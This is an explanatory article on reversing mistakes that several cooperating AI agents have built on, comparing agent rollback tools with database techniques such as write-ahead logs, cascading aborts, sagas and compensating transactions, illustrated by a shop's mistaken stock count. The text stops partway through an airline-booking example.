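# Undoing compounded actions taken by cooperating autonomous agents

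## What does it mean to undo an action that other agents have built on?

A compounded action is a mistake by one AI agent together with everything that other agents did because of it. Compounded actions arise where several agents work on the same files, databases, orders or accounts. The *flawed action* is the first mistaken step. A *dependent* is a later action, belief or record that relied on it, directly or indirectly. Reversing the flawed action does not reverse its dependents. For example, if an agent accepts an order because a stock figure is too high, correcting the figure does not cancel the order.

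Database engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, reports a design by Davies and Bjork that recorded the chain of dependencies between values, so that after a correction the system could send the new value to each transaction that had used the wrong one. The problem is harder with agents, partly because they read widely and work for minutes or hours at a time, and partly because many of their effects, such as emails to customers, are outside any database's control.

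### Agents and the state they share

An agent is a program driven by a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) limits the term to systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, such as writing files or sending messages, which excludes a chatbot that only answers. The model works from a *context*, the running text of its instructions, its earlier output and the results its tools have returned. A *tool call* is one request by the agent to read or change something outside that context, and any change the call makes there is an *effect*. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats tool calls as the only way an agent can observe or change the outside world. A complete record of tool calls would therefore include every point at which an agent's mistake could have affected something outside its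 context.

A *sub-agent* is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent or from a coordinating program. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a sub-agent that does a side task in its own context and returns only a summary, so the parent may never see the figure behind that summary. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a looser arrangement, still experimental and off by default, in which separate sessions claim work from a shared task list and message one another directly. Other companies also offer parallel agents. Lyu and colleagues list OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor, and Kimi's Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job, but the list doesn't show how often these agents write to the same records.

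*Shared state* is anything that more than one agent can read or change, such as a source file, a table of orders or a common memory store. Agents come to depend on it just by reading it. Lyu and colleagues explain that a value stays in an agent's context once the agent has read it, and the agent keeps treating it as current even after another agent changes the original. Correcting a wrong entry therefore doesn't update the agents that have already read it. Someone has to tell them about the correction or make them read the entry again.

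### Internal state and the state of the world

Zhai and colleagues split an agent's situation into two layers. The internal layer holds the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. Because this layer is data, a system can always roll it back to an earlier point. The other layer consists of the changes the agent has made to the world, only some of which can be reversed. In their words, "A better planner cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered."

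Claude Code's rewind function can undo only some of an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, the program saves a snapshot of the code before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the conversation, the files or both. The conversation is fully restored, but the files may not be: rewinding does not reverse changes that the agent made through shell commands, usually leaves a sub-agent's edits in place, and normally misses edits from other sessions unless they touched the same files. These exceptions are awkward for cooperating agents, since the changes left in place are largely other agents' work. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) presents a method for repairing an agent misled by a bad memory, and it has a similar limit. Its rollback repairs the agent's memory and its record of steps, but rerunning a tool with side effects requires either a resettable interface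 or a special action to offset the earlier effect.

Undoing a change to shared memory is more like undoing an action in the outside world than resetting an agent's internal state. Anyone with access can delete an entry, but other agents may have already read it, summarised it or acted on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, finds that deletion in current systems typically edits one representation of a record and leaves its derived copies in place. It also finds that rollback of any kind is rare, with only 27 of the 435 works it coded exposing it. That count includes both reversing a stored fact and reversing a payment, and the survey judges the second to be rarer.

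Cutting back only the internal layer can do harm. If an agent's context is cut back to a point before it sent an email, the agent has no record of sending it and may send it again. Ding and colleagues describe this hazard for agents that restart from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of their state. After the restart, the agent words its requests slightly differently, so outside systems treat them as new and an irreversible effect happens twice.

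### Commit, rollback, compensation and residue

A *commit* is the point after which a system treats a change as final and lets others rely on it. Gray traces the idea to contract law, where parties negotiate and then bind themselves with a signature. A database commits changes in transactions, which are groups of actions that take effect together or not at all. If a transaction fails before it commits, the database performs a *rollback*, which returns the state to an earlier recorded version. Other transactions never see the failed one's changes, so nothing has relied on them and there are no dependents to repair.

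After a transaction commits, only another transaction can alter its result. In Gray's example, an underpaid worker receives another payment for the difference. This is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the effect of a committed one, as a refund offsets a charge. Bookkeepers have long done the same. They annotate a wrong entry and add a correcting one instead of erasing it, so that the books keep the whole history.

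Agents can seldom keep their changes private until they commit them. Lyu and colleagues point out that a running cluster of servers or an outside service has no private buffer where an agent could stage its changes, so a write takes effect as soon as it executes. In these settings each tool call is in practice its own commit, and other agents may build on the half-finished result while the first agent works for another hour on its task.

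The *residue* is what remains different or lost after a successful rollback or compensation. Cancelling a ticket may cost a fee, and an email that misled its reader has still done so after a correction is sent. For some actions, almost the entire effect is residue. Gray calls these "real" actions and gives the cash dispenser as an example. He illustrates the point with Theseus, whose thread let him retrace his steps out of the Labyrinth but did not bring the Minotaur back to life. Zhai and colleagues sort agent actions into four classes by how fully a system can reverse them.

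When several agents are involved, compensating for an action also takes more than applying its inverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, requires an offsetting instruction for each action with side effects that may need reversing. It lists concurrency among its unsolved problems because the compensation for one agent's rollback may need to account for what the others have done in the meantime.

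### The stock-count example

Suppose a small shop has sold out of a product. A delivery of 10 cases of 12 units arrives, and an intake agent enters 1,200 units in the product record instead of 120. Five other agents act before anyone notices.

| Agent | What it did | Did it rely on the 1,200? | What the true count of 120 means for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Recorded 1,200 units | This is the flawed action | The entry is too high by 1,080 |
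| Sales | Accepted 300 orders of one unit each | Yes | The shop can fill 120 orders and cannot fill 180 |
| Messaging | Emailed 300 confirmations | Yes, through the orders | 120 emails are true and 180 are false |
| Purchasing | Cancelled a supplier order for 500 units | Yes | The shop needed those units |
| Planning | Wrote "overstocked" to shared memory | Yes | The note is false, and later readers may act on it |
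| Catalogue | Corrected the product description in the same record | No | The correction is still right |

Keeping everything would leave 180 customers waiting for goods that the shop does not have. Reversing everything would cancel 120 orders that it can ship today and discard a good product description because it is in the same record as a wrong number. The orders therefore need different treatment, even though the sales agent accepted all 300 in the same way and for the same reason. Someone also has to choose a rule, such as first come, first served, to decide which 120 customers get their goods.

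Even correcting the stock record takes more than entering the right delivery figure. If each order lowers the recorded stock by one, the record now stands at 900. Changing it to the correct delivery figure of 120 would advertise 120 free units when customers have already claimed all of them. Subtracting the error of 1,080 gives −180, the actual shortfall. The dependents also affect one another. If the supplier agrees to reinstate the cancelled order, its 500 units will cover the 180 unfilled orders with 320 to spare, and those orders will be late instead of impossible to fill. Cancelling the 180 orders before asking the supplier may therefore cancel orders that could still have been filled.

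### Three aims that share one word

"Undo" can mean restoring the old state. In the example, that would return the product record to its condition before the delivery, with a stock of zero and the uncorrected description. The record would then be wrong, because 120 units are now on the shelf. Restoring the old state suits a draft that nobody else has read or a file in a private folder, but it works poorly when the world has changed since that state was saved.

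Undoing an action can also mean reaching the state that would have existed without the mistake. The record would show the true delivery, the supplier order would stand, the planning agent would have written no note about overstocking, and the catalogue agent's correction would still be in place. This is closer to what people usually want from a repair, but it depends on choices that were never made. If the sales agent had read 120, it might have refused the last 180 orders, or it might have accepted them for later delivery against the 500 units on their way. Running the agent again with the right figure would produce only one of several plausible histories, because a language model may choose differently on a second run. Part of that history can't be restored anyway, because 180 people have already read a confirmation that they would not have received or that would have been worded differently.

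The third, more modest meaning is to reach an acceptable state from the current one. The shop ships 120 orders, asks the supplier to reinstate the 500 units, writes to offer the other 180 customers a choice between waiting and a refund, and replaces the false note in shared memory. Zhai and colleagues similarly define compensation as an action that leaves the world acceptable under the new instructions without restoring it exactly. Much earlier, in database research, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) looked for ways to undo a committed transaction whose results other transactions had already used, without aborting those transactions in a chain, in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. This aim has no single right answer, because the data don't determine who must find the result acceptable or at whose expense it should be reached.

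The three aims produce nearly the same result if nobody has read or used the mistaken value and nothing else has changed. The results diverge as more work comes to depend on that value. A tool that reports a successful undo may have met only the aim of restoring the old state, so its success rate is little evidence that it met the other two.

### A mistake, or only bad timing

The intake agent had the right information but wrote the wrong number, and the sales, purchasing and planning agents reasoned sensibly from what they read. A fault can also arise when no agent makes an error of its own. Suppose the intake agent had recorded 120, and two sales agents had each read that figure and accepted 100 orders before either updated the record. Each decision would have been sound given the figure the agent had read, but together the agents would have promised 200 units out of 120. Lyu and colleagues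 measured a real case on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software under common management. One agent copied a faulty program version while another was repairing it, and both reported success.

The two kinds of fault differ in whether they would still occur if the same agents worked strictly one after another. The double sale would not, because the second sales agent would find 20 units left. The wrong stock count would, because the intake agent would still write 1,200 and each later agent would rely on it. Better coordination therefore prevents timing faults but not an agent's own error, which it may even pass on more reliably.

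It is unclear how common timing faults are. Lyu and colleagues cite an audit of more than 200 records of multi-agent runs that attributed over a third of failures to misalignment between agents, which includes agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other. But *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) counts this misalignment as a failure of reasoning and coordination, and finds that such classifications largely omit pure timing faults because current tests rarely make agents compete for shared state. The audit's figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often timing alone causes failures.

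This difference affects the first step of recovery. After the intake agent's error, there is a particular action to correct, and the search for the actions that depend on it can start there. In the double sale, either agent's orders could stand if the other's were undone, so no particular action is the one to correct, and whoever repairs the damage must first decide whose work to treat as having come first.

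## How do databases and distributed systems undo work that others have used?

Most databases are designed so that they seldom have to undo work that others have used. Until a transaction commits, the database can reverse it exactly, and it usually makes other transactions wait so that they can't rely on the changes. If another transaction has already relied on them, the database discards that transaction's work too. After commit, neither method is available. Distributed programs face a similar limit when they send something to the outside world.

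### Undo by log

To reverse a change, a database needs the value that the change replaced, which *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* (Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, 1987) calls the *before-image*. Databases commonly keep before-images in a *log*, a file that records each change in order. Peter Bailis, quoted in Adrian Colyer's blog post on ARIES (2016), calls logging a "near-ubiquitous technique" for making the effects of transactions survive a failure.

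*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes the recovery method of that name, developed at IBM. Each log record has a number and usually holds enough information both to undo a change and to redo it. Under the *write-ahead* rule, the undo information must reach storage that survives a crash before the changed data may overwrite the old data there. Otherwise a crash could leave a half-finished transaction's value on disk with no record of the value it replaced. A transaction doesn't count as committed until its log records, including the commit record, are in safe storage. The changed data can go to disk later.

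Suppose a database crashes just after storing these four log records. T1 was entering a delivery and had not finished. T2 had changed a price and committed.

| Record | Transaction | Change | Value on disk at the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | Stock from 0 to 120 | 120 |
| 2 | T2 | Price from 8 to 9 | 8 |
| 3 | T2 | Commit | |
| 4 | T1 | Supplier order from 500 to 0 | 500 |

After the restart, ARIES goes through the log in three passes. The *analysis* pass reads forward from the latest checkpoint, which is a list of unfinished transactions and unsaved changes, not a copy of the data. It finds that T2 committed and T1 did not. The *redo* pass then brings the data up to the moment of the crash. It skips record 1, whose change is already on disk, and reapplies records 2 and 4. Each page of data stores the number of the last log record applied to it, so ARIES can determine which changes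 are missing. Record 4 belongs to T1, so this pass repeats a change that ARIES is about to reverse. Repeating it puts the database in a known state, so the *undo* pass can work backward through T1's changes without checking whether each one is present. The undo pass sets the supplier order back to 500 and the stock back to 0, and leaves the price at 9.

ARIES also logs each reversal, in a *compensation log record* that points to the next change to undo. Despite the name, these records reverse uncommitted changes. If the machine crashes again after ARIES has restored the supplier order, the next restart follows the pointer to record 1 instead of reversing record 4 again. Mohan and colleagues report that several earlier systems did reverse the same change more than once, or reversed their own reversals, and that this caused severe problems for customers. Repetition does the most harm when the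 undo step is not idempotent, meaning that it gives a different result each time it runs, as "subtract 1,080" does. An agent carrying out a repair needs a similar record of its progress, because otherwise it might refund a customer twice after an interruption.

ARIES also lets a transaction mark a *savepoint*, undo everything since that point and carry on, which would suit an agent that made a mistake late in a long task. But ARIES protects only against unfinished work, so if the intake agent had committed its wrong figure of 1,200 before a crash, recovery would restore that figure.

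### Cascading aborts

The four-line log was easy to undo because T2 had not used anything that T1 wrote. Bernstein and colleagues give an example in which T2 does. Two items, x and y, both hold 1. T1 writes 2 to x, and T2 reads x and then writes 3 to y. T1 then *aborts*, meaning it ends and the database removes its effects. Restoring x to 1 isn't enough, because T2 acted on a value that should never have existed. The database must also abort T2 and restore y to 1, which is called a *cascading abort*.

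The cascade can reach transactions that never read anything the failed transaction wrote. UNSW's lecture notes *Schedule Properties* give an example in which one transaction writes X, a second reads X and writes Y, and a third reads Y and writes Z. If the first aborts, the other two must abort as well, even though the third never used X.

A transaction counts as dependent on another as soon as it reads a value the other wrote, whatever it then does with that value. The database doesn't record how T2's program used x, so it can't determine whether T2 would have written 3 anyway.

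The rule also misses any influence that bypasses the database. Bernstein and colleagues therefore let transactions send each other messages only if the database stores them as data. Cooperating agents break this condition whenever one sends another a message or summary directly. If the database then aborted the sender's work, the rule would not require it to abort the recipient's.

### What easier undo costs in waiting

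A *schedule* is the order in which the operations of several transactions run. Database theory classifies schedules by how safely the database can abort a transaction, and transactions wait more in the safer schedules.

| Schedule | Rule | What waits | What can still go wrong before commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | A transaction commits only after every transaction it read from has committed | Commits | Cascading aborts |
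| Cascade-avoiding | A transaction reads only committed values | Reads | Restoring a before-image may erase another transaction's write |
| Strict | A transaction neither reads nor overwrites a value until earlier writers of it have committed or aborted | Reads and writes | Neither of these problems |

Without recoverability, a database can be left with no acceptable option when a transaction aborts. Suppose T2 read a value written by T1 and committed before T1 aborted. The database could keep T2's results, which depend on a value that was never committed, or violate its guarantee that committed transactions are never aborted. Delaying T2's commit until T1 finishes avoids this problem. Controlling the order of reads and writes isn't enough. According to lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, such a schedule can still satisfy *serializability*, which requires only that the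 result match some order of running the transactions one at a time.

Recoverable schedules still allow cascading aborts, which databases avoid in practice. Bernstein and colleagues explain that the database would have to track which transactions had read from which, and that one abort could force an uncontrollable number of others. Both problems go away if each read waits until the value it needs is committed.

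Strictness deals with overwriting. When x holds 1, T1 might write 2 and T2 might then write 3 without reading x. If T1 aborts, T2 doesn't have to abort too, but restoring T1's before-image would set x back to 1 and erase T2's write. In a strict schedule, T2 has to wait for T1 to finish before writing x, so every before-image is safe to restore.

Mohan and colleagues relax this rule for additions and subtractions. If the log records "add 5" instead of "change 10 to 15", several unfinished transactions can adjust the same number, and the database can undo one of them by subtracting 5 without affecting the rest. This works well for a stock count unless someone makes a decision based on the total, as the sales agent did.

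In a database, these waits typically last milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues note that agents' transactions last seconds to minutes, and sometimes hours, mostly because the model takes time to generate text. Agents also read far more than they need, such as when they search an entire code repository for a phrase. Under a strict schedule, an agent running that search would have to wait for every other agent with an unfinished edit in the repository.

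### The guarantees end at commit

All these rules stop dependent transactions from committing until the value they rely on is committed, but they don't help if that value is wrong. Suppose the shop's database had enforced a strict schedule. The intake agent writes 1,200 and commits. The sales agent waits for that commit, reads 1,200, accepts 300 orders and commits too. Every rule in the table holds, but the shop has still promised 180 units that it doesn't have. The only remaining option is compensation. One way to organise it is a saga, which divides a long task into steps with a compensation for each.

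Agents usually pass this point at once, because their writes go live without waiting in a private buffer. A buffer often wouldn't help anyway. Lyu and colleagues explain that an agent debugging a Kubernetes cluster has to change the real cluster and observe the effect before it can decide what to do next. Some databases instead write in place and roll back if something goes wrong, but an agent system often can't roll back a change to an outside service.

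Cascading abort can still work for agents inside a system that tracks everything they share. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* tested a program that records which work depends on which and aborts the dependent work when a supervising agent withdraws a plan. In live runs, supervisors withdrew plans in 120 sessions, and the program kept the withdrawn plan from corrupting later work in all of them, while the unprotected version let the corruption through. The evidence comes from one kind of task and two families of language models; supervisors from a third family never withdrew a plan. The paper also warns that cascading abort assumes effects can be reversed, which isn't true of emails and payments.

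### Programs that exchange messages

Many distributed programs have no shared database. They consist of *processes*, programs that run separately and affect one another by sending messages, as some teams of agents do. Each process can save checkpoints and restart from one after a crash. However, if a process returns to a checkpoint from before it sent a message, the recipient holds a message that the sender has no record of sending, so the recipient must also return to a point before it received the message.

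Suppose processes P and Q both start at 9:00. Q sends P a message at 9:10, and P saves a checkpoint at 9:20. P sends Q a message at 9:30, and Q saves a checkpoint at 9:40. P then crashes and restarts from 9:20, before it had sent its message. Q's checkpoint includes that message, so Q can't use the checkpoint and has to return to 9:00. That cancels the message Q sent at 9:10, which P's checkpoint includes, so P must return to 9:00 too. Both processes lose all their work even though each had saved a checkpoint. Brian Randell named this the *domino effect* in 1975. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) describes it as a single error causing several processes with uncoordinated recovery strategies to lose all ability to recover.

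To avoid the domino effect, processes need checkpoints that together form a consistent state. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, call a set of states *consistent* if every message that one process has received also appears as sent in the sender's state. A message can appear as sent but not received, because it may still be in transit. A consistent state is one that the system could have reached without a failure, even if it never did.

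Processes can produce consistent checkpoints by coordinating. In the simplest protocol, a coordinator signals every process to stop, clear its communication channels and save its state. When all have confirmed, it signals them to make the new checkpoint permanent and resume. Other protocols avoid the pause by sending a marker ahead of later messages, so that a recipient saves its state before it handles any of them. A protocol can also involve only the processes that have communicated, directly or through others, with the one starting the checkpoint. For agents, this could allow two members of a large team to create a checkpoint without stopping the whole team.

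Some agent tools also violate the definition of consistency. If a Claude Code user rewinds a conversation to before the agent delegated a task, but the sub-agent's edits stay in place, the files reflect an instruction that is no longer in the parent agent's context. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this mismatch for a single agent by restoring its context and environment together. It also keeps a memory of abandoned attempts so that the agent can use what it learned from them, which restoring a checkpoint alone would erase.

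Processes can also recover by replay. If a log holds every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, a process can restart from a checkpoint, receive the same events in the same order and return to its state before the crash. For an agent, the model's output is one of these events, so the system has to replay the recorded output instead of calling the model again. Replay can recover from a crash but can't correct a mistake, because replaying the intake agent's run produces 1,200 again. If someone changes the figure to 120, the recorded outputs that followed it may no longer make sense.

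### The output commit problem

A printer can't undo a character it has printed. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore require a system to ensure, before it sends any output to the outside world, that it can recover the state that produced the output despite any later failure. Meeting this requirement, known as the *output commit problem*, delays output. With coordinated checkpoints, for example, the processes must complete a system-wide checkpoint before any of them can release an output. The outside world may also be unable to supply an input again, so systems commonly save each input before processing it.

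Bernstein and colleagues describe the same problem in databases. A user reads the output of an unfinished transaction and types something based on it into another transaction. If the first transaction aborts, the second should too, but the database has no record of the link because it ran through a person. Holding back output until commit prevents this, unless the transaction has to show the user something to ask a question. Agents often face the same limitation because they need the response to one tool call before they can choose the next. Even so, *Cordon* (2026) and *Atomix* (2026) adapt the idea to agents by requiring a commit decision before outgoing effects leave or become permanent.

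The classical solution also assumes that a process fails by stopping. Elnozahy and colleagues exclude failures in which a process keeps running but behaves wrongly, as a mistaken agent does. A system can reach a point after which no crash will force it to withdraw an email, but there is no similar point for errors, because someone may discover a week later that the figure in the email was wrong.

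### Cascading abort in the stock-count example

Suppose the shop had kept all the agents' work uncommitted, and held back every message to customers and suppliers, until someone checked the delivery note. Cascading abort could then undo the flawed entry. It would set the stock back to zero and discard everything that relied on the 1,200: the 300 orders, the cancellation of the supplier order and the "overstocked" note. This is right for the cancellation and the note, but it goes too far with the orders, because the shop has the goods for 120 of them. The abort rule discards all 300 because the sales agent read the wrong figure before accepting any of them, even though the shop could have accepted some with a stock of 120.

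Whether the catalogue agent's correction survives depends on how finely the database tracks its data. The correction stays if the database tracks each field separately, but it is removed too if the database treats the whole product record as one item and the catalogue agent read that record before editing it.

The shop could then enter the right delivery figure and rerun the discarded work. If it had saved the 300 customer requests, the sales agent could accept 120 of them. An ordinary database program reruns quickly and makes the same choices given the same inputs, but an agent might take much longer and pick different customers each time. If the confirmations had already gone out, discarding all 300 orders would be worse still, because the shop would break 120 promises it could have kept.

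## What can compensating transactions repair after others have acted?

Compensation leaves other agents' work in place, whereas a cascading abort undoes it. The repair is exact if the other agents would have acted the same way without the mistake, or if the compensation can recalculate what they produced. If they would have decided differently, compensation can still lead to an acceptable state, though some effects of the mistake usually remain.

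### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a *saga*, to shorten the waits it causes. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, and other transactions can run between steps. The database guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions make up for those that did.

Suppose a saga has steps T1 to Tn, and every step except the last has a compensation, C1 to Cn−1. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, wrote out the rules of this model in formal logic and proved that a saga ends in one of two ways:

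- Completed: T1, T2, …, Tn
- Cancelled after step k: T1, T2, …, Tk, Ck, …, C2, C1

The last step has no compensation because the saga is complete once that step commits.

For example, an online shop might reserve goods, charge a card and book a courier. If the booking fails, *backward recovery* refunds the card and releases the goods. *Forward recovery* tries to finish the order by repeating the booking or finding another courier. A saga can combine the two by using savepoints between steps. If a five-step saga has a savepoint after step 2 and fails in step 4, it can compensate for step 3 and continue from the savepoint, keeping the results of the first two steps. The sequence is then T1, T2, T3, C3, T3, T4, T5, where C3 compensates for T3.

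In the basic model that Chrysanthis and Ramamritham formalise, any failed step cancels the whole saga. They also describe versions in which a designer can mark some steps as non-vital, so that the saga can complete without them, or supply an alternative step that starts only if the first choice fails.

In the basic model, a saga cannot be undone after its last step. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham point out that completing a saga removes the information its compensations would need, and they describe a variation that gives the last step a compensation too. This matters for agents because people often discover an agent's mistake after the job is done. In the stock-count example every step succeeded, so a saga would not have started compensating. Korth and colleagues let a user request compensation for a transaction that committed normally but later turns out to have been a mistake. A system that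 offers this has to keep the details of each step for as long as someone might find an error in it.

### When a compensation fails

The saga's guarantee holds only if every compensation eventually succeeds. Korth and colleagues require that a compensation never abort itself and that, once started, it finish even if the machine crashes partway through. In practice, programs try to meet this requirement by retrying compensations that fail. *Saga Pattern*, a guide from Temporal, whose software runs long multi-step programs, recommends retrying compensations until they succeed.

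A compensation that may run several times has to be idempotent. If a refund request times out, the program can't tell whether the money moved, so it sends the request again. To avoid a second refund, it attaches an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. For an agent, the key should come from the stored record of the original step. If the model generated a new key on each attempt, the payment service would treat every attempt as a new refund.

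A step can take effect but report a failure, for example when a card company charges a customer just before the connection drops. Temporal's guide therefore recommends registering each compensation before its step starts. The compensation then runs whether or not the charge went through, so it must do nothing if there was no charge. "Refund payment 4411 if it exists" is safe in both cases, but "send the customer €20" would pay a customer who was never charged.

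Retrying doesn't help if the customer's account has closed or a supplier refuses to reinstate an order. Temporal advises programs to log such a failure, carry on with the remaining compensations and alert a person. The saga then ends in neither of the two guaranteed ways. If the shop's refund fails but the program still releases the goods, the customer has paid for something that is back on sale. It would have been better to keep the goods reserved until someone had sorted out the refund. Carrying on is safe only when the remaining compensations don't depend on the one that failed. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for software designers, warns that a failed compensation can leave a system inconsistent.

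Designers sometimes leave out a compensation on purpose. Temporal's worked example opens a customer account in four steps. If a later step fails, the program leaves the empty account in place because it is harmless enough that removing it isn't worth the extra code.

### What others can see before a saga ends

Each step of a saga commits immediately, so other programs can read and use its result before the saga finishes. Temporal's guide advises against sagas for operations that outside observers must see happen all at once.

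Suppose accounts A and B each hold €500, and a saga moves €100 from A to B. After the first step, A holds €400. An audit program then adds up the two accounts and reports €900. If the deposit into B fails, the saga returns €100 to A, so both accounts hold €500, but the audit report still shows €900. The saga has no compensation for the report because the audit was not one of its steps.

Cooperating agents are often in the same position as the audit program. If the intake agent had run its work as a saga, it could have corrected its own stock entry, but it would have had no compensation for the sales agent's orders or the purchasing agent's cancellation. Agent systems such as SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation build on the saga model. A designer can put related steps, such as reserving a flight and ordering a special meal for it, into one saga. But the designer can include only steps that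 someone has foreseen, and any agent with access to a shared record may act on it.

### Compensable, pivot and retryable steps

Later work divided the steps by how the system can recover from a failure. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, described transactions across several databases whose parts are either *compensatable* or *retriable*. Frank (2000), in *Integrity Problems in Distributed Accounting Systems with Semantic ACID Properties*, uses a model with a third type, the *pivot*, and a fixed order:

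1. *Compensable* steps come first. The system can offset each of them if a later step fails.
2. The *pivot* decides the outcome. If it fails, the system compensates for the earlier steps. If it commits, the whole transaction counts as committed.
3. *Retryable* steps come last. Their design ensures that they will succeed sooner or later, so the system repeats them until they do.

Frank's example is a transfer between two banks. The withdrawal is the pivot and the deposit is retryable. If the withdrawal fails, there is nothing to undo, and if it succeeds, the system resubmits the deposit until it goes through. Withdrawing first removes the need for compensation, although an audit could still find the money briefly missing.

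In the online shop, reserving goods is compensable, charging the card can be the pivot, and sending the confirmation email is retryable. Sending the email last means the shop never confirms an order and then cancels it because the card payment failed. Leaving irreversible actions until the end is a simple way to avoid taking them for a transaction that then fails.

The order works only if no more than one step can both fail and be impossible to undo. If a trip needs a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel room, and either booking can fail, whichever one the agent makes first may leave the customer with a useless purchase. For steps without a compensation, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham suggest delaying the final effect. In one version, the step finishes its work and lets later steps begin, but its changes become permanent only when the whole saga commits. A hotel offers something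 similar when it holds a room for a day without payment.

Microsoft calls the pivot the saga's point of no return. After it, the system can only go forward, which works well after a crash but poorly when an input was false. If the shop confirms an order because of the wrong stock figure, retrying only makes the false confirmation email more likely to arrive.

### Countermeasures

Sagas that run at the same time can interfere with each other. In a *lost update*, one saga overwrites a change made by another. In a *dirty read*, a saga uses a value that another saga later compensates away. In a *nonrepeatable read*, a value changes between two steps of the same saga. Frank and Microsoft describe countermeasures, but each has limits.

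| Countermeasure | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic lock | A step marks a record as pending until the saga ends | Other programs have to check the mark |
| Commutative updates | Steps add or subtract amounts, so their order doesn't affect the total | Decisions based on a temporary total may be wrong |
| Pessimistic view | Steps that reduce what others can use come early, and steps that increase it come late | The shop may turn away orders that it could have filled |
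| Rereading | A step checks that a value hasn't changed before updating it | The value may have been wrong from the start |
| Version file | The system logs every change to a record, so that it can put late arrivals in the right order | Actions outside the records stay as they are |
| Choice by risk | Designers use sagas for low-risk updates and stricter transactions for high-risk ones | Someone has to estimate the risk |

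A semantic lock or a pessimistic view could have helped in the stock-count example, but only if the saga had included checking the delivery note before the intake agent's entry became final. A lock would have marked the 1,200 units as pending, while a pessimistic view would have kept the recorded count at zero until the check was complete.

According to Frank, Den Danske Bank, then Denmark's largest bank, used commutative updates to keep account balances the same at two computer centres that backed each other up. Each update ran at the nearest centre first and reached the other shortly afterwards. Because the updates could run in any order, both centres arrived at the same correct balance. But two people could withdraw money at the same moment, one through each centre, and together take out more than the account held, because each centre approved the payment using an out-of-date balance.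 The bank accepted this risk because the second centre usually caught up quickly and customers had to give a day's notice before withdrawing large sums.

### Compensating without aborting the dependents

Korth and colleagues set out when a transaction C soundly compensates for a mistaken transaction T. Another transaction *depends* on T if it reads a value that T wrote, provided that T had not aborted by then and no surviving update from another transaction had replaced the value. This definition covers only direct readers, so tracing a chain of dependents means applying it again to each one.

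The theory requires C to have the same effect as an ordinary undo if no one has used or changed the data since T. Other transactions may see the data before C or after it, but never halfway through. C must also preserve any condition that the dependents established, if that condition already held before T. For example, if a dependent made sure that no account was overdrawn, C must not leave an account overdrawn.

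The main criterion compares two histories that start from the same state, S. The actual history, X, contains T, its dependents and C. The imagined history, Y, contains only the dependents. The compensation is *atomic* if some such Y exists for which

X(S) = Y(S)

where X(S) and Y(S) are the states in which the two histories end. In other words, the database looks as though neither T nor C had ever run.

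Two operations *commute* if the result is the same in either order. Korth and colleagues prove that the compensation is atomic if every operation of the dependents commutes with every operation of C. The actual order is T, D, C, where D stands for the dependents' operations. Since D and C commute, the result is the same as for T, C, D, where C directly follows T and cancels it, leaving only D. The proof assumes that the dependents would have performed the same operations if T had never run.

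Additions to a balance meet the criterion. Suppose an account holds €100. T deposits €50 by mistake, and another transaction then deposits €20, bringing the balance to €170. C subtracts €50, leaving €120. The second deposit alone would also have produced €120, so the compensation is atomic. The second deposit depends on T because it read the balance T had changed, but it would have added €20 to any balance.

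A decision based on a threshold can fail the criterion. Suppose the account holds €900 and T deposits €200 by mistake. A second program, which opens a €500 credit line for any customer with at least €1,000, finds €1,100 and opens one. C then subtracts €200. The balance returns to €900, but the customer now has a credit line that the program would have refused without T. The operations don't commute, because the program would have read €900 if C had run first. A check that compared only what each program wrote would miss this, because one wrote to the balance and the other to the credit line.

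C could also close the credit line, which would restore the earlier state exactly if the customer hadn't used any of the credit. If the customer has already spent €300 of it, closing the line leaves a debt that would not have existed without the mistake.

Sometimes a compensation can repair a dependent's result without running the dependent again. Suppose T adds a wrong value of 100 to a table that contains 10, 20 and 30, and a long calculation then finds an average of 40. C can delete the wrong value and correct the average directly, with the same result as repeating the calculation on the right data: (4 × 40 − 100) / 3 = 20. C can do this because it has the formula for an average and the log shows which calculation used the wrong value. Correcting the average doesn't repair a decision that someone has already based on the 40.

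### Accepting a different result

Many useful compensations fail the exact test, so Korth and colleagues also define a weaker one, which requires only that the actual and imagined results stand in a chosen relation, R. A typical R requires that if some important condition holds in the imagined result, it also holds in the actual one. They prove that a compensation meets this test if it commutes with the dependents up to R and no other transaction overlapped with T. Unlike the simple theorem about commuting operations, this one applies to programs that make decisions.

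Their airline example shows the difference. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the airline has already turned away 10 requests. T reserves the last 5 seats, so the system refuses another customer who asks for 3. T's customer then cancels.

| | Reserved seats | Refused requests |
|---|---|---|
| After T and its compensation | 95 | 11 |
| If T had never happened | 98 | 10 |

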